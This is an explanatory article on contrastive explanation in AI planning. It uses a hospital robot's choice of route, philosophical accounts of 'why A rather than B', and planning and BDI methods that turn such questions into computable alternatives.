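# Explaining why an AI planning agent did A rather than B, and why the difference in reward is not enough

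## How a planning agent chooses between two actions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out ahead of time which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal or earn as much reward as it can. Its uses include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and shipping, according to the thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026). A planning agent is any system that chooses its actions by working out what they will lead to, using either a model of its task or values learned from experience.

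People who work alongside a planning agent, or who have to approve it, sometimes ask why it did one thing when they expected another. Explainable planning is the research field that tries to answer them. Much of its work concerns questions of the form "why did the agent do A rather than B?", and an answer has to start from how the agent weighed A against B.

A hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a nurses' station. It can go round by a long corridor (action A) or take a short cut through a ward (action B). The example is invented, with round numbers that are easy to check, but the dilemma is familiar in the field. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan built their explanation method around an indoor robot with a direct route and a slower one on which it was less likely to hit something or disturb people (*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, 2020).

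### When every action has one certain result

Classical planning is the traditional way to state such a task. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) defines a planning problem as having four parts. The first is a set of fluents, which are statements that can be true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the pharmacy". The second is the initial state, which lists the fluents that are true at the start, and the third is the goal, which lists those that must be true at the end. The fourth is a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that the current state must meet before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true and those it makes false.

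Driving down the corridor has the precondition that the robot is at the pharmacy. Its effect is that the robot is at the nurses' station and no longer at the pharmacy. If the planner counts minutes, this action has a cost of 8. Driving through the ward has the same precondition and effect but a cost of 4. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan with the lowest possible cost is optimal. Pozanco and colleagues call all the other sequences that reach the goal the plan's alternatives. If the B in "why A rather than B?" could have worked, it is among these alternatives.

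The robot goes through the ward because that plan has a cost of 4, the other plan that reaches the goal has a cost of 8, and nothing else counts. Classical planning assumes that the agent knows the whole situation, that only its own actions change anything, and that each action has one fixed result. Such a model cannot represent a trolley that stands behind the ward door only on some days.

A designer who worries about trolleys can add a penalty of 6 to the ward drive. The ward's total penalty is then 10, which is 2 more than the corridor's, so the robot takes the corridor, as the designer wants. But this replaces a chance event with a fixed number, and anyone who later inspects the model will find the 6 but nothing about trolleys.

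### When results are uncertain

A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions whose outcomes can depend on chance. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from experience), describes its parts. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a single number that may be negative, and moves to a new state. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state.

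"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state, which has to record whatever about the past still matters. If trolleys crowd the ward door at mealtimes, the hospital robot's state should include the time of day. Without it, the robot will use one average risk that is too low at noon and too high at midnight.

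Because the agent cannot be sure which state an action will lead to, a fixed list of actions is no longer enough. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state or, in some systems, the probability of taking each action. Reward replaces the cost used in classical planning. As Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly like one that minimises expected cost if the reward is the negative of the cost. Much of what holds for one setting therefore also holds for the other.

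The textbook's example shows why an agent should not always choose the action with the largest immediate reward. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery may drain it, and then somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Recharging earns nothing immediately, so an agent that counted only the next reward would have no reason to do it. The benefit comes entirely from the cans the robot collects afterwards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, says the main difficulty in computing a good policy is balancing the reward the agent gets now against the chance of ending up in a state from which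 it can earn little.

The Q-value folds both considerations into one number. It is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and follows a given policy from then on. Written out:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. V(s′) is the total reward the agent expects from s′ onward under its policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and Σ means summing over all possible next states. So for each possible next state, the agent adds the reward for the step to the discounted reward it expects afterwards and multiplies the total by the state's probability. It then sums the results. Lee notes that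 a task with a definite end needs no discounting. A single delivery has a definite end, so γ is 1 for the hospital robot and can be omitted.

An agent with a model of its task can compute Q-values by working backward. It starts with the known value of being finished, then calculates the values of the states one step before the end, two steps before, and so on. Lee uses the word "planning" only for computation from a known model. An agent without a model can try each action many times and average the total rewards that follow. This average approaches the true Q-value as the number of trials grows. In either case, the agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

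### The corridor, by a margin of two

In the hospital, each minute subtracts 1 from the robot's reward and a delivery adds 20. The corridor takes 8 minutes and nothing goes wrong there. The ward takes 4 minutes, but the robot has a 0.2 chance of hitting a trolley at the ward door, which subtracts 30. After a collision, the robot still makes its delivery and loses no time.

| Route | What happens | Probability | Total reward |
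|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (A) | Delivery after 8 minutes | 1 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Ward (B) | Delivery after 4 minutes, no collision | 0.8 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| Ward (B) | Delivery after 4 minutes, one collision | 0.2 | 20 − 4 − 30 = −14 |

The corridor has a Q-value of 12, and the ward has a Q-value of 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × (−14) = 10. The ward's Q-value also equals 20 − 4 − 6, where 6 is the expected collision penalty, 0.2 × 30. The robot takes the corridor because its Q-value is higher.

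The ward's reward of 10 is an average that no single trip earns. Out of five typical trips, four earn 16 and one earns −14, for a total of 50. On four days out of five, the ward would have earned 4 more than the corridor, so a nurse who walks through it every morning and seldom meets a trolley has good reason to find the detour odd.

Two terms that Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton help clarify such a question. The fact is what happened, here the drive down the corridor. The foil is the alternative that the questioner has in mind and that did not happen, here the drive through the ward. Questioners often leave the foil unsaid, so the explainer has to guess it. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) treat this guess as an inference about what the questioner is thinking.

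The reward difference is the Q-value of the fact minus the Q-value of the foil, which here is 12 − 10 = 2. For classical plans it is the difference in cost, which was also 2 after the designer added the surcharge of 6 to the ward. The Q-value of the foil assumes that the agent takes the foil action once and then returns to its own policy, not that it follows a different policy for hospitals in general.

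The size of the 2 depends on the scale the designer picked. With a minute at 1, the margin is worth two minutes of the robot's time. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the margin would be 20 and the robot would still take the corridor, since, as Grand-Clément points out, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. Changing the ratios between rewards can change it. Setting a collision at 30 and a minute at 1 makes one knocked trolley as bad as half an hour of driving, and the robot did not learn that ratio from experience; someone chose it. The 2 alone also doesn't show which gains and losses produced it, a drawback of Q-values that Anderson and colleagues noted in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019).

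### Why a choice in a sequence is harder to explain

Early research on explainable AI dealt largely with programs that make a single decision, such as reporting a fracture from an X-ray. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), traces that emphasis to a research programme at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. A common tool from this early research is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output.

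Baier and colleagues grant that feature attribution, applied to a planning agent, may reveal which features of the situation influenced an action. They object that it does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. The hospital robot, for example, chooses its route at the pharmacy, with no trolley in sight. It decides based on a possible collision with a trolley at the ward door, a state it never reaches because it goes the other way. Scoring the features the robot could see at the pharmacy therefore cannot reveal the trolley's role in the decision.

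An action's value depends as much on the agent's later choices as on the states it later reaches. Suppose the robot could wait one minute at the ward door for the way to clear, and its policy was always to do so. Going to the ward would then earn 20 − 5 = 15 for certain, and the robot would choose it. Only what the robot would do on arrival has changed in this version; the ward and the trolleys are the same. The merit of a planned action nearly always depends on the actions after it, unlike a classifier's verdict on one X-ray, which doesn't depend on what the classifier will do next. Sukkerd and colleagues give this as a reason why users struggle to judge such agents, since it is hard for a person to work out the full long-term consequences of each possible action.

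Baier and colleagues also distinguish three things an explanation can address, namely the decisions and whatever influenced them, the algorithm that produced the decisions, and the environment as the agent represents it. Any of the three could cause the detour, and the nurse would see no difference. The collision risk may outweigh the saved minutes, as it does in the example. But a robot might equally take a corridor because its search stopped before it had considered the ward, or because its model still contains trolleys that the hospital moved last month.

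Baier and colleagues also argue that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics have worked on these problems too separately, and they claim that every explanation method from one area applies in principle to the others. In practice, transferring a method may be difficult, because a planner with an explicit model can run again under changed conditions, while an agent that learned by trial and error may have little more than its Q-values. Baier and colleagues themselves attribute the differences between the areas partly to the information available to each kind of system. Still, the hospital robot's problem is the same however it arrived at its figures of 12 and 10.

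The robot reaches the nurses' station after eight minutes. The nurse knows the pharmacy is four minutes away and asks why the robot took the corridor rather than the ward.

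## How explaining "A rather than B" differs from explaining A

If the nurse had asked only why the robot took the corridor, the answer could have included many causes: somebody had ordered the medicine, the battery had enough charge, the robot's map showed where the corridor leads, a delivery earns 20, and trolleys sometimes stand behind the ward door. All of these except the trolleys would also have helped to bring about a drive through the ward, so they don't explain why the robot took one route rather than the other.

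Philosophers in the 1980s worked out most of the differences between a plain question, "why A?", and a contrastive question, "why A rather than B?". Their examples involved bank robbers, barns and university invitations.

### One fact, several answers

In a well-known story, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who discussed the story in 1981, with what seems to be the first case for contrastive explanation. Garfinkel pointed out that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, while the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all. Sutton's reply is true either way, but it answers only the first question. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state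 of affairs relative to a definite range of alternatives.

Germund Hesslow, another philosopher, gave the example of a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, and sprinklers would have stopped it, yet nearly everyone would name the cigarette as the cause. Hesslow argues that this is because people silently compare this barn with ordinary barns. In Miller's account of the idea, a cause must pass two tests to explain why this barn burned and the others did not. This barn would not have burned without the cause, and the others would have burned with it. Oxygen passes the first test but fails the second, because the other barns also contain oxygen and did not burn.

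A different comparison calls for a different answer. Suppose someone also dropped a cigarette in the barn next door, where sprinklers put the fire out. Since a cigarette was dropped in both barns, the lack of sprinklers explains why this barn burned rather than that one. In an example from Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries that suffered the same drought, but the government's failure to store food may explain that.

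The explanation of the hospital robot's drive also depends on the foil. The trolleys explain the drive when the foil is the ward, but they are irrelevant when the foil is staying at the pharmacy. In that case, the explanation is that a delivery adds 20 to the reward while the drive subtracts only 8.

### Lewis, Lipton and the two invitations

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is too large to give in full. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with its own causes, and Lewis includes the birth of the driver's grandmother. Every answer to a why-question is therefore partial, and the person asking needs some way to indicate which part they want. One way is to add "rather than B", which limits the question to whatever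 is in A's causal history but would not have been in B's, had B happened instead.

Lewis gives the example of his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there, rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains. That preference was one of the causes of his trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so he counts it as a wrong answer to the contrastive question.

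Lipton considers a case in which Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Yet it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. Rewording the test to cover kinds of event instead of particular events doesn't help. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation of some kind would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. The reworded test would therefore reject the Monash invitation even if only Monash had invited him, when the invitation is a good explanation.

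Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes from a 1990 paper, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". The history of not-Q is what actually happened on the way to Q's not happening. Lewis compares the fact with an imagined history that would have led him to Oxford, whereas Lipton compares it with the real history in which he did not go there. Under Lipton's condition, the letter from Monash explains the choice if Oxford sent no letter; otherwise, something else must explain it.

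An engineer could easily make the mistake that Lipton describes. Suppose the engineer tells the nurse that the robot took the corridor because the corridor was clear. A clear corridor would not have caused the robot to drive through the ward, so the answer passes Lewis's test whether or not the ward was clear. It meets the Difference Condition only if the ward was not also clear. Recent papers tend to blur the two accounts. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Difference Condition as citing a cause present in P's causal history and absent from Q's. This omits Lipton's "not", so a reader could take it as either account.

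The Difference Condition has gaps, several of which Lipton acknowledges. The term "corresponding" is left undefined. Cambridge sent no invitation either, but that has no bearing on the choice between Monash and Oxford. He also grants that real cases seldom contain a single causal difference, and that a fuller account must cover differences that work against each other. A planning agent's choices usually involve such opposing differences. The route through the ward was faster, but its trolleys counted against it. The condition identifies the trolleys as a cause of the detour, but it gives no way to show that they outweighed the four minutes.

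### Does "rather than" add anything?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that explaining "A rather than B" does not differ from explaining A, and needs no special theory. Someone who asks "why A rather than B?" takes for granted that A happened and B did not. On Temple's view, they are just asking "why A and not B?", which is an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact.

Lipton replies by treating this as a two-step recipe, in which we first explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. The recipe gives the same answer for every foil that P rules out. But suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well. The altitude can explain why he won rather than Christie, who is an ordinary runner at that height, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also an altitude specialist. The recipe also fails when both events could have happened. Smith developed paresis,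 a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. We can explain this contrast by saying that only Smith had syphilis, but not by saying that Smith's paresis ruled out Jones's, because it didn't.

Miller adds the example of a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders by their legs, eyes, wings and sting. In its simple table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but bees have four wings and a sting, whereas flies have two wings and no sting. Someone who knows only that a picture shows four wings can't give all the causes of the label "bee", which also depends on the other features, but can still say why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly". Miller argues, following Lipton, that if the question were really "why bee and not fly?", a proper answer would need all the causes of the label being "bee" and all the causes of it not being "fly".

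A defender of Temple could say that nobody gives all the causes in reply to a plain question either, as Lewis insists. Much then depends on how complete an answer to a plain question has to be. Philosophers later argued over whether all scientific explanations are contrastive or none are, a debate that Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, considers merely linguistic. The race example is harder to dismiss as linguistic, because the altitude is a good answer about Christie and a bad one about Williams, whatever we call the question.

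### When the contrast helps and when it makes things harder

A complete plain explanation would show that the event had to happen. For most real events nobody can give one, because it would have to list every condition that mattered. A contrastive explanation takes for granted whatever the fact and the foil have in common, including things that neither party knows about. Lipton calls the result "sufficiency on the cheap". The engineer can explain the detour to the nurse without knowing how the robot's wheels work, because the wheels would have worked the same way in the ward.

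Naming a foil also narrows the question. Johnson could have lost the race in countless ways, each requiring a different past, so it is hard to say what would have been different if he had lost, but easier if the question is about losing to Christie. Narrowing the question also has practical uses. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke and an owner who receives the complete list of causes. Many of them also cause the car to run normally, and removing one of those would only disable the engine. The owner does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

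In other cases, explaining "A rather than B" is harder than explaining A. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose, and also why it rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. We can assume that the glass held when we explain only the rise, but the contrastive question requires us to explain why it held. Similarly, if Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still explains Smith's paresis, but a doctor who wants to explain why Smith fell ill rather than Jones has to find something else, and may not be able to.

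A question about a planning agent can involve an alternative that the planner never evaluated. The nurse might ask why the robot took the corridor rather than waiting a minute at the ward door for the trolleys to move. If the planner has no action for waiting, it never compared the two, and its calculation for the corridor won't show this. To answer the nurse, the engineer has to know what is missing from the planner's model.

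### Imagined foils and real ones

A foil can be something that never happened, such as the trip to Oxford, or a second real case, such as Jones's good health. In 2002, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber used this distinction to divide explanatory questions into four types. The hospital robot can illustrate these types, as Miller reports them.

| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why did the robot take the corridor? |
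| P-contrast (within an object) | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why did the robot take the corridor rather than the ward? |
| O-contrast (between objects) | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did this robot take the corridor, while the other one took the ward? |
| T-contrast (over time) | Why does a have P at one time, but Q at another? | Why does the robot take the corridor at noon, but the ward at midnight? |

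The answers can have little in common. The other robot may have a smaller penalty for collisions. At midnight the chance of meeting a trolley may fall from 0.2 to 0.05. This would raise the ward's expected reward to 20 − 4 − 1.5 = 14.5, above the corridor's 12.

Miller reduces the three contrasts to two kinds of question. In a counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", the foil is imaginary. In a bi-factual question, "why P but Q?", both events happened, in different situations. Contrasts between objects and over time are bi-factual. He knew of no earlier work in artificial intelligence on bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. He cites a study in which some intensive care doctors wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

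Miller defines the answers using structural causal models. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and each of the others has a function that computes its value from other variables. In the insect program, the variables include the number of legs, the number of eyes and the sting, and the last function turns them into a label. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used these models to define an actual cause. Roughly, a set of variables having certain values is an actual cause of an event if the variables did have those values and the event did happen, changing those values while holding certain other variables fixed at their actual values would have prevented the event, and no smaller set of variables would do.

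Miller's contrastive cause is a pair of such values. Call the fact φ and the foil ψ, and let X be one or more variables. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of φ rather than ψ if it meets five conditions:

1. X = x is all or part of an actual cause of φ in the real situation.
2. ψ is false in the real situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation, where other variables in the model take new values, X = y is all or part of an actual cause of ψ.
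4. X = x and X = y have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth condition, the Difference Condition, removes the shared causes. For "bee rather than fly", it removes the six legs, which are a cause of the label "bee" but would also have been a cause of "fly". This leaves two differences: a bee has a sting and a fly does not, and a bee has four wings while a fly has two. The fifth condition makes sure that the explainer includes every real difference.

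The third condition requires the explainer to consider a hypothetical situation, which seems closer to Lewis's account than to Lipton's, even though Miller presents the definition as a version of Lipton's rule. He probably could not have avoided this, because the robot made only one trip, and Lipton concedes that his account works smoothly only where there are two real cases to compare. For bi-factual questions, Miller drops the hypothetical situation and instead requires that X = y be all or part of an actual cause of ψ in the other real situation. If the two situations involve different versions of a program, the answer may also cite a function that changed between them. An engineer would need this to explain why the robot changed its route after an update.

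Miller also shows how far Temple's objection holds. He proves that if exactly one of the fact and the foil must happen, the actual causes of the fact are the same values that appear in the first half of the contrastive pair. For example, if every picture shows either a bee or a fly, then every pictured insect has six legs, so the number of legs cannot make a difference to the label. One can therefore turn a contrastive question into a plain one, but only by adding an assumption that removes the shared causes.

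A cause counts as an explanation only if the questioner doesn't already know it. Miller therefore defines explanations relative to what the questioner knows, and his demonstration with a small planner depends on this. The planner has three actions. A1 requires condition P1 and achieves goals G1 and G3. A2 requires condition P2 and achieves goals G2 and G3. A3 requires nothing and makes P2 true. The planner selects A1 or A2 when that action's condition holds and it achieves at least one of the planner's current goals.

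The clearest case is bi-factual. On two occasions, G3 is the only goal. The first time, P1 holds and P2 does not, so the planner selects A1. The second time, the conditions are reversed, so it selects A2. Someone who has seen only the two actions asks why they differ. The explanation is the change in which condition held. It leaves out the goal because the goal was the same both times, even though the questioner doesn't know what it was. For example, a hospital robot might take the corridor on Monday because the ward was shut, and go through the ward on Tuesday because the corridor was shut.

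Miller's example with an imagined foil contains a slip. He makes G1 and G3 the goals, lets both conditions hold, and has the planner select A1 but not A2, although under his rules G3 and P2 would also trigger A2. The example works if G1 is the only goal. The planner then selected A1 rather than A2 because G1 was a goal and G2 was not, and selecting A2 would have required the reverse. A questioner who already knew that G1 was a goal needs to be told only that G2 was not.

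In the last case, the goal is G2, and the planner selects A3 to make P2 true. Someone who knows the goals and the actions asks why it did not select A2. If they know that A2 requires P2, there is nothing to explain, because they could work out that P2 must have been false. If they do not know this, the explanation is that A2 requires P2. The questioner then lacked part of the planner's model, and no further fact about the situation would have helped.

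Every choice in these examples depends on which actions are possible and which goals they serve. The hospital robot's two routes were both possible and served the same goal, so only a preference explains why it took one rather than the other.

### An agent that fetches coffee

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) sets out to explain agents that do have preferences. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent explicitly records what it believes, what it wants and which courses of action it has committed to, and it usually picks from plans its programmers wrote instead of computing new ones. Winikoff represents these plans as a tree, with the overall goal at the top, smaller goals branching off below it, and actions at the ends. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch, and others require it to choose one.

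In his example, the agent's goal is to get coffee, which it can do in three ways. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, is free and decent, but she has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. One day the agent picks up its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. It also had money and could have used a colleague's card, but Ann was out.

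To answer the plain question "Why did you get your own card?", Winikoff's method works through the part of the tree above that action and collects six explanatory factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a valuing. Desires are the goals that the action serves, except those that merely offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee". Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Valuings are preferences, which the method includes wherever the agent could have taken another option but did not.

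The contrastive question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Winikoff uses the foil, getting a colleague's card, to filter the six factors. The method finds the lowest goal in the tree that lies above both the fact and the foil, which here is getting a staff card. It keeps the factors that come from the choice at that goal or from below it on the path to the fact, and discards those from higher up.

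| Factor in the plain answer | Why the plain answer includes it | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | The card serves this goal | Removed, since a colleague's card serves it too |
| A staff card was available | Kitchen coffee requires one | Removed, since this holds for either card |
| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | Removed, since it concerns where to get coffee |
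| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | It had money for the shop | Removed, since it concerns where to get coffee |
| The agent had its own card | It could not have picked up the card otherwise | Kept |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | It could have used either | Kept |

The filter also removes the conditions of earlier actions. Winikoff argues that a person who asks about one action found nothing odd in the actions before it. In this example, getting the card was the agent's first action, so there were no such conditions to remove.

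By Lipton's standard, the answer should still leave out the fact that the agent had its own card, because a colleague's card was available too, as in the case of the two invitations. Having its own card would not have been a cause of taking a colleague's, so this factor meets Lewis's test but not the Difference Condition. Only the preference separates the two cards, and it gives the order in which the agent ranked them without a reason for the ranking, much as "12 is more than 10" ranks the corridor above the ward. Winikoff notes that a designer can add the effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would allow a more precise answer.

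When the questioner names no foil, the method considers every action that could have come first if the agent had chosen differently at some point above the fact in the tree, finds the contrastive answer for each, and combines them. It removes a factor only if every possible foil would remove it. This caution can cancel the whole benefit of a contrastive answer. The coffee agent could have started by getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office or walking to the shop. Both walks diverge from what the agent did at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing for those foils, and the combined answer has all six factors again. For the shop, the filter even keeps Ann's absence, although her absence made kitchen coffee no more attractive than shop coffee.

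Stating a foil cuts the coffee answer to a third of its length. To find out how much the filter usually shortens an answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 goals and actions, at most five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. For every action in every tree, a program simulated a run in which the agent took that action and compared the plain answer with the contrastive answer for each possible foil. Once the plain answer has more than ten factors, the median contrastive answer stays about the same length, so the filter removes more factors as the plain answer gets longer.

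The contrastive answer can't be longer than the plain one, because it is made by filtering the plain one. Its length also levels off as agents get larger, which is useful because large agents' plain answers are too long to read. Winikoff modelled the random trees on a single hand-made tree with 22 nodes, but he also found that contrastive answers were substantially shorter on two trees from a programming competition. These lengths are for questions that state the foil, B, so they don't show what happens when the method has to combine answers. They also count only factors and don't measure whether shorter answers help people, which Winikoff tested separately with volunteers.

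In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer contrastive questions about BDI agents from a log of what the agent did. Their method first finds the plan that led to the fact. It then looks for a plan that would have led to the foil and, if there are several, picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan required and searches the log for the last event that made each one false. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online rather than getting one from the fridge. Their answer is the moment the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge.

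Davies and Esfandiari compare this with Winikoff's approach, which they say would reduce the answer to the belief that no beer was available. Both methods find the same missing condition, but Ex-Plan adds when and how it came to be missing. However, Ex-Plan needs a stated foil, and Davies and Esfandiari have tried it on only three small programs. They also acknowledge that it can't always explain why an agent preferred one plan when it could have followed either. If someone asked it about the two staff cards, it would search the log for an event that made the colleague's card unavailable, but no such event occurred.

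## Turning the question into an alternative the planner can compute

The hospital robot makes only one decision, between two routes, so an engineer who hears "rather than the ward" knows what to compare. In a plan with dozens of actions, the engineer also has to settle when B would have happened and what the agent would have done next, because B's effect on the total reward depends on the rest of the plan.

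### What people ask about plans

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, drew up six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do what I would have done?
3. Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need a new plan now?
6. Why don't I need a new plan now?

The last two questions come up when events during a plan's execution differ from what someone expected. The second and third are contrastive, and Fox and colleagues argue that the first often is too. In a short plan, the purpose of A is obvious, so a person who asks about it probably means "I would have done B".

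One proposal is to follow the original plan up to the disputed point, insert B, and have the planner work out the rest. The best plan it finds with B forced in is the foil plan, whose cost can be compared with the original's. However, the planner may simply undo B and carry on as before. Forbidding it to return to the earlier state prevents an immediate reversal, but the planner may still return to the old plan a few steps later.

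Fox and colleagues give an example with two rovers that collect samples and take pictures. Rover0 takes a rock sample, and someone asks why Rover1 didn't take it. Fox and colleagues removed Rover0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. The foil plan lasts 63 time units instead of 53, and Rover1 does everything. They admit that "the other plan is worse" isn't much of an answer, since someone could then ask why Rover0 sits idle. When they required Rover0 to do something, the planner had it drive to the rock and stop. When they required it to achieve a goal without taking that sample, the planner found no plan. Taking the rock sample is the only job Rover0 can do, because it can't reach the soil sample and only Rover1 has a camera that works for the picture.

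### A study of 168 questions

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected questions from people who already understood the task. They showed three animated plans to 15 participants recruited online, none from a planning background. In one plan, a family crosses a river under rules about who may sail the boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot arranges objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each video until they ran out of questions, which took 44 minutes on average and produced about 11 questions each.

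Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions and 11 were "how" or "what" questions. Six of the "why" questions had nothing to do with the plan, such as one about a square that changed colour in the animation. Krarup and colleagues count the other 151, or 89.9% of all the questions, as contrastive.

That share depends heavily on how the researchers counted. If a participant named no alternative, the researchers supplied one, that the agent should not have done A. The largest group, 75 questions, has this form, and only 35 questions named another action that should have replaced A. The statistical test also compared "why" with "how" and "what", so it can't show how often people have a particular B in mind. It does show that people who know the task mostly want to hear about the planner's decisions. The instructions for two of the videos steered participants toward such questions, but participants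 could ask anything about the first video, and 65 of their 67 questions about it began with "why".

### Seven kinds of question, seven constraints

Krarup and colleagues sorted the 151 questions into seven kinds and worked out how to turn each into a constraint on the planning problem. They write the constraint into the problem, a step called compilation, so that an ordinary planner can solve the result.

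The running example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Two robots can't be at the same shelf. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone unloads there, and can't do this while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets. The plan's cost is its duration, 20.003 minutes.

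| Kind of question | Times asked | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why leave A out, rather than include it? | 17 | Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2 at shelf 6? | The plan must include A |
| Why include A, rather than leave it out? | 75 | Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | The plan must not include A |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load pallet 2? | Keep the plan up to this point, do B, then plan again |
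| Why do A before B, rather than after? | 10 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2? | A can happen only after B |
| Why do A outside a time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 2 outside minutes 11 to 13? | A can happen only inside the window |
| Why not do A inside a time window? | 2 | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | A must happen inside the window, and may happen at other times too |
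| Why do A now, rather than much earlier or later? | 6 | Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8, rather than at least 8 minutes later? | A must happen, and only before or after the new time |

Tom's drive to shelf 2 looks pointless because both shelves are ready by then. Without the drive, the plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom would be at shelf 1, where Jerry needs to unload, so Tom would have to fetch and deliver pallet 2 instead.

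The two questions about minutes 11 to 13 sound nearly the same but have different answers. If Jerry may unload pallet 2 only in that window, the planner gives the delivery to Tom, and Jerry never unloads it. If Jerry must unload it in that window, no plan works, because Jerry can't get there in time.

### One question from start to finish

Tom reaches shelf 6 three minutes into the plan. Pallet 2 is there and has to go to the next shelf Tom visits, so a user might well ask why Tom doesn't load it.

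The user's question is of the first kind in the table, so the constraint is that Tom must load pallet 2 at shelf 6 at some point. To impose it, the program adds a new fact to the model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start. It then makes a copy of the loading action with one extra effect, which makes the fact true. Finally, it adds the fact to the goal, so no plan can reach the goal unless Tom loads the pallet.

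The planner solves the new problem as it would any other. In the foil plan, Tom sets up shelf 6, then drives to shelf 1 and sets it up. He comes back for pallet 2 and delivers it to shelf 1. Jerry brings pallet 1 as far as shelf 5 and delivers it once Tom is out of the way. A separate program then checks that this plan is valid in the original model, because users who trust their own model have little reason to accept an answer from an altered one.

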